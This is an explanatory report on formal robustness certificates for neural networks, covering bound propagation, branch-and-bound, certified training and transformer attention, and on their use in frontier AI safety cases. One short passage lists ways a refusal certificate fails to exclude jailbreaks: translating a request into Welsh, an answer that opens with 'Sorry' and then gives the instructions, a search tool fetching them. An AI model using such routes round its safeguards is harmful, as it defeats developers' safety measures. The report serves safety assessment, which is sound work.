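# Formal robustness certificates as evidence in safety cases for frontier AI models

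## What a robustness certificate is and what a safety case asks for

A robustness certificate is a mathematical proof that a neural network's output keeps a stated property for every input in a stated set. A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough to use for a given purpose in a given setting. Computer scientists developed certificates, mostly for image classifiers and other networks that are small by present standards. Safety cases are older and come from the British nuclear industry. Some developers now promise safety cases for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, and certificates are a possible source of evidence. At present these developers rely mainly on testing. A proof is stronger than a test where it applies, so the value of certificates to a safety case depends largely on how much they can cover.

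### Adversarial examples and proofs that none exist

In *When to Trust AI*, Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023) reproduce a dashboard-camera picture of a red traffic light with one pixel turned green, which makes a neural network classify the light as green. They concede that this example is arguably artificial, but they also show a road sign on which an attacker had modified the digit 3, and modern cars have misread signs like it. An adversarial example is an input, like these, that is very close to one the network classifies correctly but that the network classifies differently.

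A classifying network is a function $f$. It takes a list of numbers (for a picture, the brightness of each pixel) and returns a list of scores, one for each possible answer, and the answer with the highest score wins. To rule out adversarial examples, one first has to say exactly what would count as one. A specification does this. It consists of a set of inputs together with a property that the output must have for all of them. For robustness, the set is usually everything within a small distance $\epsilon$ of one example $x$; this is the perturbation set. The property is that the correct answer $c$ keeps the highest score:

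$$\text{for all } x' \text{ with } \lVert x'-x\rVert_p \le \epsilon: \quad f_c(x')-f_i(x')>0 \ \text{ for every other answer } i$$

The difference $f_c(x')-f_i(x')$ is the margin of $c$ over $i$. The value of $p$ determines how distance is measured. With $p=\infty$, no number in the input may change by more than $\epsilon$; with $p=2$, the limit applies to straight-line distance. A robustness certificate is a proof of the whole statement, which a single counterexample $x'$ would refute.

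Kwiatkowska and Zhang use a toy network with two inputs and two outputs, small enough to check by hand. It relies on the function ReLU, which leaves a positive number alone and replaces a negative one with zero:

$$z_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2),\quad z_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$$

$$z_3=\mathrm{ReLU}(z_1+3z_2),\quad z_4=\mathrm{ReLU}(-z_1+2z_2)$$

$$y_1=z_3,\quad y_2=-2z_3-z_4$$

For the input $(1, 0)$ the scores are $y_1=4$ and $y_2=-9$, so the first answer scores higher by 13. If each input changes by up to 0.5, $x_1+x_2$ and $x_1-x_2$ cannot fall below zero, so the first two ReLUs have no effect, and $z_3$ equals $4x_1-2x_2$, which is at least $4(0.5)-2(0.5)=1$. The margin $y_1-y_2$ is $3z_3+z_4$, and since $z_4$ is never negative, the margin is at least 3. These few lines are a complete certificate for $\epsilon=0.5$, covering infinitely many inputs.

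Widening the radius to 1 makes the specification false, because the perturbation set then includes the input $(0,0)$, where both scores are zero and so is the margin. This is the only point in the square where the margin is zero, so a tester could draw a million random inputs from the square and truthfully report finding no counterexample. The missed point is only a tie in this toy network, but in a large network it can be a red light misclassified as green, and an attacker would search for such inputs deliberately.

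Proofs for networks of any real size require a program called a verifier, which takes a network and a specification and answers "proved", "refuted" or "unknown". A verifier is sound if it never answers "proved" when the specification is false, and complete if, given enough time, it proves every specification that is true. Neither property is much use alone. A program that always answers "unknown" is sound. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, point out that an ordinary search for adversarial examples counts as complete if it answers "proved" whenever it finds nothing, because it cannot find an adversarial input where none exists. Such a search is not sound, so its "proved" is a test result rather than a proof.

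Verification that is both sound and complete requires a lot of computation. For ReLU networks the exact problem is NP-complete, as Szász and colleagues note, and the worst-case running time of every known method grows very rapidly with network size. Incomplete verifiers scale better. Many of them use bound propagation, which computes guaranteed upper and lower bounds on each layer's values from the previous layer's bounds. These bounds are often loose, and when they are too loose to determine whether the specification holds, the verifier returns "unknown". Researchers usually report a certified rate, the share of tested inputs for which the verifier proves the specification. An input outside that share may still be robust.

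A certificate is also local, meaning it covers one example and one radius. A proof about one photograph of a traffic light does not show that the model is robust on another.

### From text to logits: the parts of a transformer

Frontier models are transformers whose main input is text. A program called a tokeniser first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, often of 100,000 entries or more. The model then looks up an embedding for each token, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers set during training. Embeddings, like pixels, can change by a tiny amount, so a distance $\epsilon$ has an obvious meaning for them. It has no obvious meaning for text, because changing a token means replacing it with a different one, such as "cat" with "car", with nothing in between.

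From here on the model keeps one list of numbers, a vector, for each position in the text. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, dozens in a large model. Each layer computes a correction to each vector and adds it. The running total at each position is called the residual stream.

Attention is the part of a layer that moves information between positions. From the vector at position $i$ the layer computes three shorter vectors by multiplying with learned matrices: a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. It compares the query at one position with the key at another to get an attention score, and a function with the name softmax turns the scores into weights:

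$$s_{ij}=\frac{q_i\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}},\qquad a_{ij}=\frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_m e^{s_{im}}}$$

Here $d$ is the number of entries in the query vector. The weights are all positive and add up to one. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 give weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The layer then averages the values $v_j$ with these weights, multiplies the result by another matrix, and adds it to the residual stream at position $i$. In a model that generates text, the average at position $i$ includes only that position and earlier ones. Each layer runs many of these computations in parallel, each called an attention head.

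The other part of a layer is a feed-forward network, which resembles the toy network above but is much larger and processes each position separately. Normalisation steps in between rescale the vectors to keep them from growing too large. Attention differs more from the toy network because it multiplies together quantities that all depend on the input (queries with keys, and attention weights with values), whereas the toy network multiplied its inputs by fixed weights.

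After the last layer, a final matrix turns the vector at the last position into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary. The logits correspond to the scores $f_i$ in the robustness formula. Another softmax turns them into probabilities. The software around the model picks a token, either the most probable one or a random draw, appends it to the text and runs the model again. An answer of 500 tokens takes 500 rounds, and after the first round the input includes tokens that the model produced. A proof that one logit stays above all the others therefore covers only a single next token, which is not enough to prove something about a whole answer.

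### Claims, arguments and evidence

The usual definition of a safety case goes back to the UK Ministry of Defence. *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (Sujan, Habli and colleagues, 2016) gives it as a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence, that makes a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that a system's risks are acceptable in one particular use and setting. A safety case for a pump therefore covers that pump on a particular rig, not the pump in general.

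A safety case makes a top-level claim, for instance that a pressure vessel will not burst in normal operation. It supports the claim with evidence, perhaps the record of a test at one and a half times the working pressure. The argument explains why the record supports the claim: the vessel in service is made of the same steel as the tested one, and twenty years of ageing will use up less than the spare strength found in the test. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) treats the argument as a core element that cannot be skipped, since evidence alone does not show what it is evidence for. A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a step in the argument, such as the discovery that someone repaired a weld after the test. Whoever writes the case has to answer the defeater or accept it openly as remaining risk.

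Safety cases began with the 1957 fire at the Windscale reactor in north-west England. Sujan and colleagues trace the requirement for them to the licensing scheme that Parliament created two years later. The *Nuclear Installations Act 1965*, which consolidated the earlier legislation, requires the operator of a nuclear plant to hold a licence. One of the standard conditions of that licence is an adequate safety case (Wilkinson 2002, *Safety Cases*). The present British regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), still works this way, with separate conditions for producing safety cases and for reviewing them periodically.

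Other industries followed, often after a disaster. The chemical industry began writing safety reports under European rules prompted by the 1976 Seveso accident. The offshore oil industry adopted safety cases after the 1988 explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people, and railways and defence procurement adopted them in the 1990s. In each industry, the regulator sets a goal and the operator has to show how it meets that goal, knowing that a competent and independent regulator will challenge the reasoning. Wilkinson, who worked in offshore safety regulation, says the main benefit comes from writing the case. While preparing its case, one operator noticed long stretches of pressure-relief pipe without emergency shutdown valves and spent about £6 million fixing this before any regulator asked. Most of the evidence for safety cases consists of stories like this one. Sujan and colleagues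 found no empirical evidence that regulation through safety cases works better than regulation without them. Industries adopted the method because writing the reasoning down seemed plainly better.

Frontier AI developers came to safety cases through their own policies. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), several of them have voluntarily published plans since 2023 for finding and controlling serious risks, above all from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, from cyberattacks and from models that act autonomously. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, began a research programme on safety cases in 2024. In January 2025, Pistillo (2025) wrote in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* that no frontier company had yet published a safety case. A month later, Google DeepMind (2025) committed to preparing them and defined a safety case as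 an "assessable argument" that severe risks have been reduced to an acceptable level.

Google DeepMind's current rules, set out in its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), are based on critical capability levels. These are abilities that could heighten the risk of severe harm if the developer took no precautions, such as giving people of modest means real help towards a biological weapon. Once a model reaches one of these levels, the company adds a safety case to its risk assessment, and an internal governance body must find the remaining risk acceptable before the company releases the model to outside users. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) similarly recommends that every frontier developer make a "strong argument" that its models will not significantly raise the chance of catastrophe. Anthropic publishes its own reasoning in Risk Reports every three to six months.

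Google DeepMind lists automated evaluations, threat modelling and red teaming (deliberately attacking the model to find its failures) as evidence for such arguments. One of its examples is a refusal rate together with a measured resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safeguards. Anthropic similarly recommends a strong case that safeguards are hard to circumvent by jailbreaking. Claims of jailbreak resistance extend to inputs that nobody has tried yet. Testers can sample these inputs, but a certificate would cover a whole set of them at once, so formal proof could have a role in a frontier safety case.

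### Five inferences from a certificate to a safety claim

Suppose a developer has a certificate for one dangerous request. It proves that the token "Sorry" has the highest logit at the start of the model's answer for every change to the request's embeddings within $\epsilon$. The developer wants to conclude that nobody can get dangerous help from the product. Reaching that conclusion from the certificate requires five inferences, and an assessor can accept some of them and reject the rest.

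1. The calculation is right: a verifier that rounds a lower limit up where it should round down may report a margin of 0.001 when the true minimum is −0.001.
2. The deployed network matches the mathematical one: verifiers usually reason about exact real numbers while hardware rounds, and Szász and colleagues give the sum $2^{24}+1-2^{24}$, which is 1 in exact arithmetic and 0 in single precision.
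3. Real inputs fall inside the perturbation set: an attacker who translates the request into Welsh changes nearly every token and can land far outside any small neighbourhood of the original.
4. The property excludes the harm: an answer can open with "Sorry" and go on to give the instructions anyway.
5. The component's guarantee carries over to the system: the model may refuse while a search tool in the same product fetches the same instructions from the web.

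## How bound propagation proves a property of a network

The first of the five inferences, that the calculation is right, depends on the verifier's method, which for networks of any size is usually bound propagation. A network with two inputs and two ReLUs is enough to show how the method works, where it loses precision and how a verifier can recover it:

$$y=\mathrm{ReLU}(z_1)+\mathrm{ReLU}(z_2),\qquad z_1=x_1+x_2,\quad z_2=x_1-x_2$$

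The inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ each range over $[-1,1]$, and $z_1$ and $z_2$ are the values that go into the two ReLUs. Since a ReLU returns the larger of zero and its input, $y$ is the largest of the four numbers $0$, $x_1+x_2$, $x_1-x_2$ and $2x_1$. None of these can exceed 2, and $y$ equals 2 at the input $(1,0)$, so the maximum of $y$ is 2 and the specification "$y$ is at most 2.5" is true. Listing the possibilities works here because two ReLUs have only four combinations of on and off. With 300 ReLUs there can be more than $10^{90}$ combinations, so a verifier has to work with ranges of values instead.

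### Intervals

Interval bound propagation computes a lower and an upper limit for every number in the network, one layer at a time. In the example, $x_1+x_2$ and $x_1-x_2$ both lie between $-2$ and 2. A ReLU never decreases when its input grows, so the verifier can apply it to both ends of a range, which turns $[-2,2]$ into $[0,2]$. Adding two such ranges puts $y$ between 0 and 4. Since 4 is more than 2.5, the verifier returns "unknown".

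For a whole layer that multiplies its input by a matrix $W$ and adds a vector $b$, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, keep track of the centre $\mu$ and the half-width $r$ of each range:

$$\mu' = W\mu+b,\qquad r'=|W|\,r$$

The matrix $|W|$ contains the absolute values of the entries of $W$, because a minus sign flips a range without changing its width. The calculation takes about as much computation as running the network twice. It is sound because each range contains every value the number can take.

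For $y$ to equal 4, $x_1+x_2$ and $x_1-x_2$ would both have to be 2, which requires $x_1=2$, an input outside the permitted square. The verifier cannot rule this out because after the first layer it keeps only two separate ranges, with no record that both depend on the same inputs. Each further layer adds to the error, and *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024) cites findings that the error grows exponentially with the depth of the network.

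### Lines instead of numbers

Linear bound propagation keeps some of the lost information by bounding each value with a linear function of the inputs. The sums in a network are linear already, so only the ReLUs need a relaxation, which means replacing an operation by simpler limits that contain it. Suppose the verifier knows that a ReLU's input $z$ lies in $[l,u]$. If $l$ is at least zero, the ReLU passes its input through unchanged, and if $u$ is at most zero it always returns zero. Either way the verifier needs no approximation. The remaining ReLUs, with $l<0<u$, are unstable, and for them two straight lines enclose the bent graph:

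$$\alpha z\;\le\;\mathrm{ReLU}(z)\;\le\;\frac{u(z-l)}{u-l},\qquad 0\le\alpha\le 1$$

The upper line joins the two ends of the graph, $(l, 0)$ and $(u, u)$. The lower line passes through the origin and can have any slope $\alpha$ between 0 and 1.

In the example $l=-2$ and $u=2$, so the upper line is $(z+2)/2$ for both ReLUs. Substituting it gives

$$y\;\le\;\frac{z_1+2}{2}+\frac{z_2+2}{2}\;=\;\frac{(x_1+x_2)+(x_1-x_2)}{2}+2\;=\;x_1+2\;\le\;3$$

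The two occurrences of $x_2$ cancel, which they could not do when the verifier had only ranges. The bound falls from 4 to 3, which is still above 2.5, so the answer remains "unknown".

This is the method of CROWN, which Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) presented in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*. In a deep network CROWN starts at the output and works backwards. To find an upper bound, it replaces each ReLU by its upper line if the ReLU contributes with a positive weight and by its lower line if the weight is negative. It then multiplies through the preceding layer's matrix and repeats, until the output has an upper bound $a\cdot x+b$ in terms of the input alone. Over all inputs within $\epsilon$ of $x_0$, with no number changing by more than $\epsilon$, the largest value of that expression is

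$$a\cdot x_0+b+\epsilon\sum_i|a_i|$$

In the example, $x_0$ is the origin, $\epsilon$ is 1, $a$ is $(1,0)$ and $b$ is 2, which again gives 3. To certify robustness, the verifier computes a lower bound on the margin in the same way and checks that the bound is positive.

The lines for a given layer depend on $l$ and $u$, so CROWN first has to bound the inputs of every earlier ReLU, with a backward pass for each layer. For $m$ layers of $n$ neurons, the total work grows as $m^2n^3$. This growth is steep, but Zhang and colleagues still bounded networks of more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core. The radii they certified were sound but small. On a seven-layer network for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the average radius they could certify against one randomly chosen wrong answer was 0.00169. If the full range of a pixel's brightness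 is 1, that is less than half of one of its 255 steps.

Early versions of these methods needed a new derivation for each type of network. Xu, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond*, automated the derivation with a software library, auto_LiRPA. It represents a network as a graph of elementary operations, each with its own rule for producing linear bounds, and combines the rules much as deep-learning software computes gradients. Xu and colleagues prove that the backward procedure is sound on any such graph if the rule for each operation is sound, so an assessor can check the rules one at a time. The library can also work forwards, bounding each intermediate value in terms of the inputs, and it can compute bounds for changes in the network's weights. Some other verifiers propagate geometric shapes such as zonotopes, which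 are boxes sheared so that several values can vary together. Kwiatkowska and Zhang rank zonotopes between intervals and general polytopes in precision.

### Choosing the slopes

The slope $\alpha$ of the lower line can be chosen freely, but a bad choice can make the bound much looser. CROWN uses slope 1 when $u$ is at least as large as $|l|$ and slope 0 otherwise, which minimises the area between the line and the ReLU. On large networks, this rule gave certified radii up to 26% larger than Fast-Lin, an earlier method that used the same slope for the upper and lower lines.

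Minimising the area for each neuron separately is only a rule of thumb, and it can give a loose bound on the output. In the example, suppose we want a lower bound on $y$. With slopes $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$, the lower lines give $y\ge\alpha_1z_1+\alpha_2z_2$. Here $u$ and $|l|$ are equal, so CROWN sets both slopes to 1, which gives $y\ge 2x_1\ge-2$. Setting both slopes to 0 gives $y\ge 0$, and 0 is the true minimum.

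Alpha-CROWN, the method of *Fast and Complete* (2020), searches for good slopes by gradient ascent. It computes how the final bound would change if each slope moved slightly, adjusts all the slopes, and repeats. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid line, so the certificate is sound even if the optimiser finds poor slopes. Poor slopes only make the bound less precise, and the verifier can stop at any moment and keep the best bound so far.

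Better slopes for the lower lines do not improve the upper bound of 3, however. Both ReLUs enter $y$ with a positive weight, so the upper bound depends only on their upper lines. These cannot be lowered, because any line that is on or above the ReLU at both ends of the range is also on or above the line that joins those two points throughout the range. The upper line, the line $0$ and the line $z$ enclose a triangle, which is the smallest convex region that contains the ReLU's graph on $[l,u]$. A verifier that relaxes the two neurons one at a time therefore cannot prove an upper bound below 3.

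In 2019, Salman and colleagues identified this limit as a barrier for the whole family of such methods. Xu and colleagues note that Salman and colleagues had also unified these methods in a single framework of convex relaxation. Faster hardware or a better solver can bring a verifier up to the barrier, but getting past it requires considering several neurons together. In the example, $y$ equals $x_1+1$ at all four corners of the input square, and because $y$ is convex, it cannot exceed $x_1+1$ anywhere in the square. So $y\le x_1+1\le 2$, which is exact and one less than the single-neuron bound. The single-neuron bound is looser because it allows each ReLU its own worst case, although the two worst cases cannot occur at the same input. Ataei (2026), in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, proves a similar result for transformers, where relaxing one operation at a time gives a sum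 of separate maxima instead of one joint maximum. Joint relaxations exist for larger groups of neurons, but Xu and colleagues note that they typically require far more computation.

### Splitting into cases

Branch-and-bound overcomes the barrier by splitting the problem into cases. The verifier picks an unstable ReLU and considers the inputs with $z \ge 0$ separately from those with $z \le 0$. In each case that ReLU is linear, so it needs no relaxation. If the bound proves the specification for a case, the verifier closes that case. Otherwise it splits the case again on another ReLU. Closing every case proves the specification.

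Splitting the example on the sign of $z_1$ settles one side at once. When $z_1\le 0$ the first ReLU contributes nothing, so $y$ is at most $(z_2+2)/2$, which is at most 2. On the other side $y$ is at most $z_1+(z_2+2)/2$, and this still reaches 3 at the input $(1,1)$. That side needs another split, on the sign of $z_2$, and the finished proof has three cases:

| Case | Upper bound on $y$ | Largest value on the square |
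|---|---|---|
| $z_1\le 0$ | $(z_2+2)/2$ | 2 |
| $z_1\ge 0$ and $z_2\le 0$ | $z_1=x_1+x_2$ | 2 |
| $z_1\ge 0$ and $z_2\ge 0$ | $z_1+z_2=2x_1$ | 2 |

The verifier can now return "proved" for the claim that $y$ is at most 2.5, although the network is unchanged from when the verifier returned "unknown".

A verifier can also split the range of an input. In the example, splitting $x_1$ at zero lowers the bound only to 8/3, which is still too high, so the choice of split matters. Kwiatkowska and Zhang describe rules for quickly estimating how much each possible split would improve the bound and choosing the one with the largest estimated improvement.

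Each split also supplies a fact that the verifier can use, namely the sign it has just assumed. In the last case of the table $y$ equals $2x_1$, and if the verifier took the smallest value of $2x_1$ over the whole square it would get $-2$. But the case contains only inputs for which $z_1$ and $z_2$ are not negative, so subtracting any positive multiple of either from $y$ gives a valid lower bound:

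$$y\;\ge\;2x_1-\beta_1(x_1+x_2)-\beta_2(x_1-x_2),\qquad \beta_1,\beta_2\ge 0$$

With $\beta_1=\beta_2=1$, the right-hand side is zero everywhere, and the bound rises from $-2$ to 0. Beta-CROWN builds such multipliers into bound propagation. As with the slopes, any permitted value gives a valid bound, so the verifier can search freely for values that give a tighter one. It also needs no separate program to enforce the assumed signs.

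*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the winning verifier, alpha-beta-CROWN, combines these methods. It optimises the slopes for the intermediate and final bounds jointly, splits on neurons, and runs the bound calculations on graphics processors. It also adds cutting planes, which are extra inequalities that rule out combinations of values the network cannot produce. A year earlier, its developers had added a method for discarding parts of a case already shown to be harmless. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that this method cut both problem size and running time by more than half on one type of control problem.

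Savings like these matter because each extra split can double the number of cases. *Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) reports typical times per attempt on small attention models of 0.1 to 0.2 seconds for CROWN, 1.5 to 3.7 seconds for alpha-CROWN, and 268 to 395 seconds for branch-and-bound.

### Exact methods and why the problem is hard

Branch-and-bound is complete for ReLU networks if it can continue until it has fixed every sign and it checks which combinations of signs are possible. The number of cases can then grow exponentially. Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that the verification problem is NP-complete. A proposed counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it, but finding one is at least as hard as a large class of well-known search problems, none of which has a known fast general method. This is good reason to think that no other method avoids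 exponential growth in general.

The reason is that ReLUs can imitate logic. Take a formula made of $m$ clauses such as "$a$ or $b$ or not $c$", and make each variable an input between 0 and 1, where 1 means true. The expression

$$1-\mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(1-a-b-(1-c)\bigr)$$

equals 1 when the clause is true and 0 when it is false. Inputs such as 0.4 are neither true nor false, but $a-\mathrm{ReLU}(2a-1)$ is zero when $a$ is 0 or 1 and positive in between, so it can serve as a penalty. Let the network add up the values of all the clauses and subtract a penalty for each variable. Its output reaches $m$ only if every input is 0 or 1 and every clause is true. A verifier that proves "the output stays below $m$" has thereby proved that no choice of true and false satisfies the formula, which is a standard NP-complete problem in disguise. Depth is not what makes this hard, since Kaulen, Shavit and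 Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, cite a 2021 proof by Sälzer and Lange that covers even very simple networks.

The earliest complete verifiers relied on general-purpose solvers. Katz and colleagues built theirs, Reluplex, on satisfiability modulo theories (SMT), a technique that combines logical search with arithmetic. Reluplex first treats the ReLUs' inputs and outputs as loosely connected variables and looks for a counterexample that satisfies the linear constraints. It then repairs the ReLUs whose input and output do not match, and splits on a ReLU only when repeated repairs fail. Zhang and colleagues report that Reluplex could take several hours to find the nearest adversarial example for a network of 300 neurons. NeuralSAT, a current descendant, records each combination of signs that it finds to be impossible and avoids that combination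 elsewhere in the search.

Mixed-integer programming instead gives each unstable ReLU a switch $\delta$ that is either 0 or 1. For a ReLU with input $z$ and output $h$, the constraints are

$$h\ge 0,\qquad h\ge z,\qquad h\le u\delta,\qquad h\le z-l(1-\delta)$$

These limits force $h=z$ when $\delta=1$ and $h=0$ when $\delta=0$, so the description is exact. Solvers begin by letting $\delta$ take any value between 0 and 1. The largest possible $h$ is then $u(z-l)/(u-l)$, where the last two limits meet, and this is CROWN's upper line. The exact methods therefore start from the same relaxation as bound propagation and require the same search over signs. They also need tight values of $l$ and $u$, which leave fewer switches and a smaller gap. Alpha-beta-CROWN uses mixed-integer programming on smaller networks, with ranges computed by alpha-CROWN.

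### Training a network to be provable

NP-completeness describes the worst case, and a developer can try to build networks that are far from it. Certified training does this by including the verifier's bound in the quantity that training minimises. Gowal and colleagues combine two terms:

$$L=\kappa\,\ell\bigl(f(x),c\bigr)+(1-\kappa)\,\ell\bigl(\hat f(x,\epsilon),c\bigr)$$

Here $\ell$ is the usual training loss, which penalises a low score for the correct answer $c$. The first term applies it to the network's actual scores, and the second to a worst case $\hat f$ built from interval bounds, with the correct answer's score at its lower bound and every other score at its upper bound. Training starts with $\kappa=1$ and $\epsilon=0$, which is ordinary training, and gradually increases the radius and the weight on the worst case. For handwritten digits at radius 0.3, this method reduced the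 share of test images without a proof of correct classification from the previous best of 19.32% to 8.05%.

Interval bounds work surprisingly well in training, given that they are the loosest of all, because training moves the weights to values where these bounds are tight. Tighter relaxations often train worse networks, which Mao and colleagues attribute partly to a less smooth loss. Among the leading recent methods, SABR applies interval bounds only to a small box around the most damaging input that an attack can find, and MTL-IBP mixes the interval loss with the loss on such an input. Neither method's training loss is a sound bound on the worst case over the full set, but the certificates are still valid because a sound verifier checks the network after training.

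Certified training lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs. Mao and colleagues trained a standard seven-layer network on CIFAR-10 in several ways, and Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos later searched more thoroughly for the best settings of the certified training methods on the same architecture. They verified the results with alpha-beta-CROWN. A radius of 2/255 lets each colour value change by up to two of its 255 steps. In the table, adversarial training means training on inputs found by an attack, without using bounds.

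| Training | Radius | Correct on unaltered images | Correct and certified | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | none | 91.27% | not measured | Mao and colleagues |
| Adversarial | 2/255 | 88.67% | about 0% | Mao and colleagues |
| SABR | 2/255 | 81.96% | 64.11% | Kaulen and colleagues |
| Adversarial | 8/255 | 78.71% | about 0% | Mao and colleagues |
| MTL-IBP | 8/255 | 54.18% | 35.27% | Kaulen and colleagues |

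Training for provability thus lowers accuracy by about 9 percentage points at the smaller radius and 37 at the larger one, and many images still have no certificate. An assessor faces an awkward choice, because the adversarially trained network may well be more robust than the SABR network, but nobody can prove it. At radius 2/255, it classified 72.41% of images correctly under strong attack, more than SABR can certify, and it is also more accurate on unaltered images. Yet the verifier could not certify any of the first ten images, a small sample, within 1,000 seconds each.

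The figures for certified training are probably somewhat too high. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos chose settings by their results on the test images, as is usual in the field, and when they chose on separate images, the results were almost always worse. They also found that progress at the larger radius has stalled. A carefully tuned version of plain interval training, the 2018 method with later refinements, certifies 35.35% of images at radius 8/255. This is slightly more than the newer MTL-IBP in the table, though with lower accuracy on unaltered images. Giving the verifier more computing time did not help much. Cutting its limit from 1,000 seconds to 100 per image reduced total computing time for the SABR networks at radius 2/255 from 1,585 hours to 227, and left the best trade-offs between accuracy and certification unchanged.

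## Why attention is hard to bound

Attention contains two operations that are harder to bound than a ReLU. One is the product of a query and a key, which both depend on the input. The other is the softmax, in which a change to one score alters every weight. As with ReLUs, treating quantities that vary together as independent loosens the bound. Methods for attention differ mainly in how much of this dependence they keep.

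### Products of two uncertain numbers

Take a single product $xy$ in which $x$ and $y$ each lie between 0 and 2. Interval arithmetic puts the product between 0 and 4. Linear bound propagation needs something linear in $x$ and $y$, which means a plane above or below the curved surface $z=xy$. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, derived one plane of each kind for the first transformer verifier. If $x$ lies in $[l_x,u_x]$ and $y$ in $[l_y,u_y]$, then

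$$l_y x+l_x y-l_x l_y\;\le\;xy\;\le\;u_y x+l_x y-l_x u_y$$

Each plane comes from multiplying two nonnegative quantities. Expanding $(x-l_x)(y-l_y)\ge 0$ gives the lower plane, and expanding $(x-l_x)(u_y-y)\ge 0$ gives the upper. In the example, the lower plane is 0 and the upper plane is $2x$.

The upper plane touches the surface along two edges of the square and lies above it elsewhere. At $x=2$, $y=0$ it gives 4, while the product is 0. This gap matters when both factors depend on the same input. Suppose $x=1+t$ and $y=1-t$, with $t$ between $-1$ and 1, as can happen when the same token feeds both the query and the key. The product is $1-t^2$, which never exceeds 1. The upper plane gives $2+2t$, which reaches 4, so its upper bound is no better than the one from interval arithmetic.

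A mirror-image plane covers the surface from the other side. In general it is $l_y x+u_x y-u_x l_y$, and here it is $2y$, which also reaches 4. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, combine the two in a method they call BuFFeT. The smaller of two valid upper bounds is always a valid upper bound, but it has a crease where the planes meet, and bound propagation cannot carry a creased surface through many layers cheaply. BuFFeT rewrites the crease as a ReLU:

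$$\min(2x,\,2y)=2x-\mathrm{ReLU}(2x-2y)$$

It then relaxes this ReLU as in an ordinary network. Replacing the ReLU with its lower line, of slope $\alpha$, gives the plane $2(1-\alpha)x+2\alpha y$, which is valid for every $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. With $\alpha=\tfrac12$, the plane is $x+y$, which equals 2 for every $t$, so the bound falls from 4 to 2. Setting $\alpha=0$ gives the plane of Shi and colleagues.

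BuFFeT comes in two versions. One uses a quick rule based on area to pick $\alpha=0$ or $\alpha=1$ for each product, which would leave the bound in the example at 4. The other uses gradient steps to search for good slopes, as alpha-CROWN does for actual ReLUs.

Liu and colleagues tested both on ten models that label reviews as positive or negative. Eight were standard transformers with one, two, three or six layers, and two were versions of TinyBERT, a compressed four-layer language model. Each model had 140 tasks, 1,400 in all. In each task, the embedding of one word could change, and the researchers searched for the largest radius each method could certify, with the method of Shi and colleagues as the baseline. On one-layer models, the three methods performed about equally. The searching version certified radii up to 3.6 times as large as the baseline's on six-layer models and up to about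 2.7 times as large on TinyBERT. These are the best cases, not averages, though the searching version did worse than the baseline on only one task. It also took longer, with the average time for the six-layer model trained on film reviews rising from 11 seconds to 16 minutes. In a smaller comparison on a three-layer model at a fixed radius, BuFFeT improved the lower bound on the margin by only 0.46% on average.

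No plane can give an upper bound below 2 in the example. The product is 0 at the corner $(0,0)$ and 4 at the corner $(2,2)$, so any plane that lies on or above the surface at both corners must be at least 2 at their midpoint. To reach the true maximum of 1, a verifier has to use the fact that $x$ and $y$ depend on the same $t$.

Zonotopes, which the previous section described as sheared boxes, can do this. A zonotope represents each value as a centre plus multiples of shared unknowns that range from $-1$ to 1, and $1+t$ and $1-t$ are already in this form. Their product is $1-t^2$. Since $t^2$ lies between 0 and 1, so does the product, and the bound is exact. *Fast and Precise Certification of Transformers* (Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2021) extends zonotopes to perturbations limited by total change or straight-line distance, and shows how to pass them through dot products and the softmax.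 Its verifier, DeepT, certified average radii 28 times larger than the best earlier method did. It could also certify long texts against an attacker who may replace every word with any of its synonyms. Checking those combinations one at a time would have taken 100 to 1,000 times longer. Liu and colleagues did not include DeepT in their comparison, so their results do not show whether fused planes improve on zonotopes.

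### Bounding the softmax

Shi and colleagues treated the softmax as a chain of simpler steps. They bounded the exponential of each score with straight lines, added the bounds to get the denominator, bounded its reciprocal, and multiplied the pieces using the planes above. A purely backward pass needs a matrix for each pair of positions to track how one depends on the other, so the number of matrices grows with the square of the text's length. To avoid this, they worked forwards through the attention layers, expressing everything in terms of the few words that may change, and backwards through the rest. In a test on small models trained on Yelp reviews, this cut the time from 140 seconds to 26 and left the certified radius almost unchanged.

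The resulting bounds were much tighter than interval bounds but loosened quickly as layers were added. With one layer, the average radius Shi and colleagues could certify for a change to one word in a Yelp review was 48% of the distance to the nearest real word that changed the model's answer, and with three layers it was 7%. They had already simplified the models by removing the variance from the normalisation steps, and they left out BERT, then a standard pretrained language model, because it was too hard to verify tightly.

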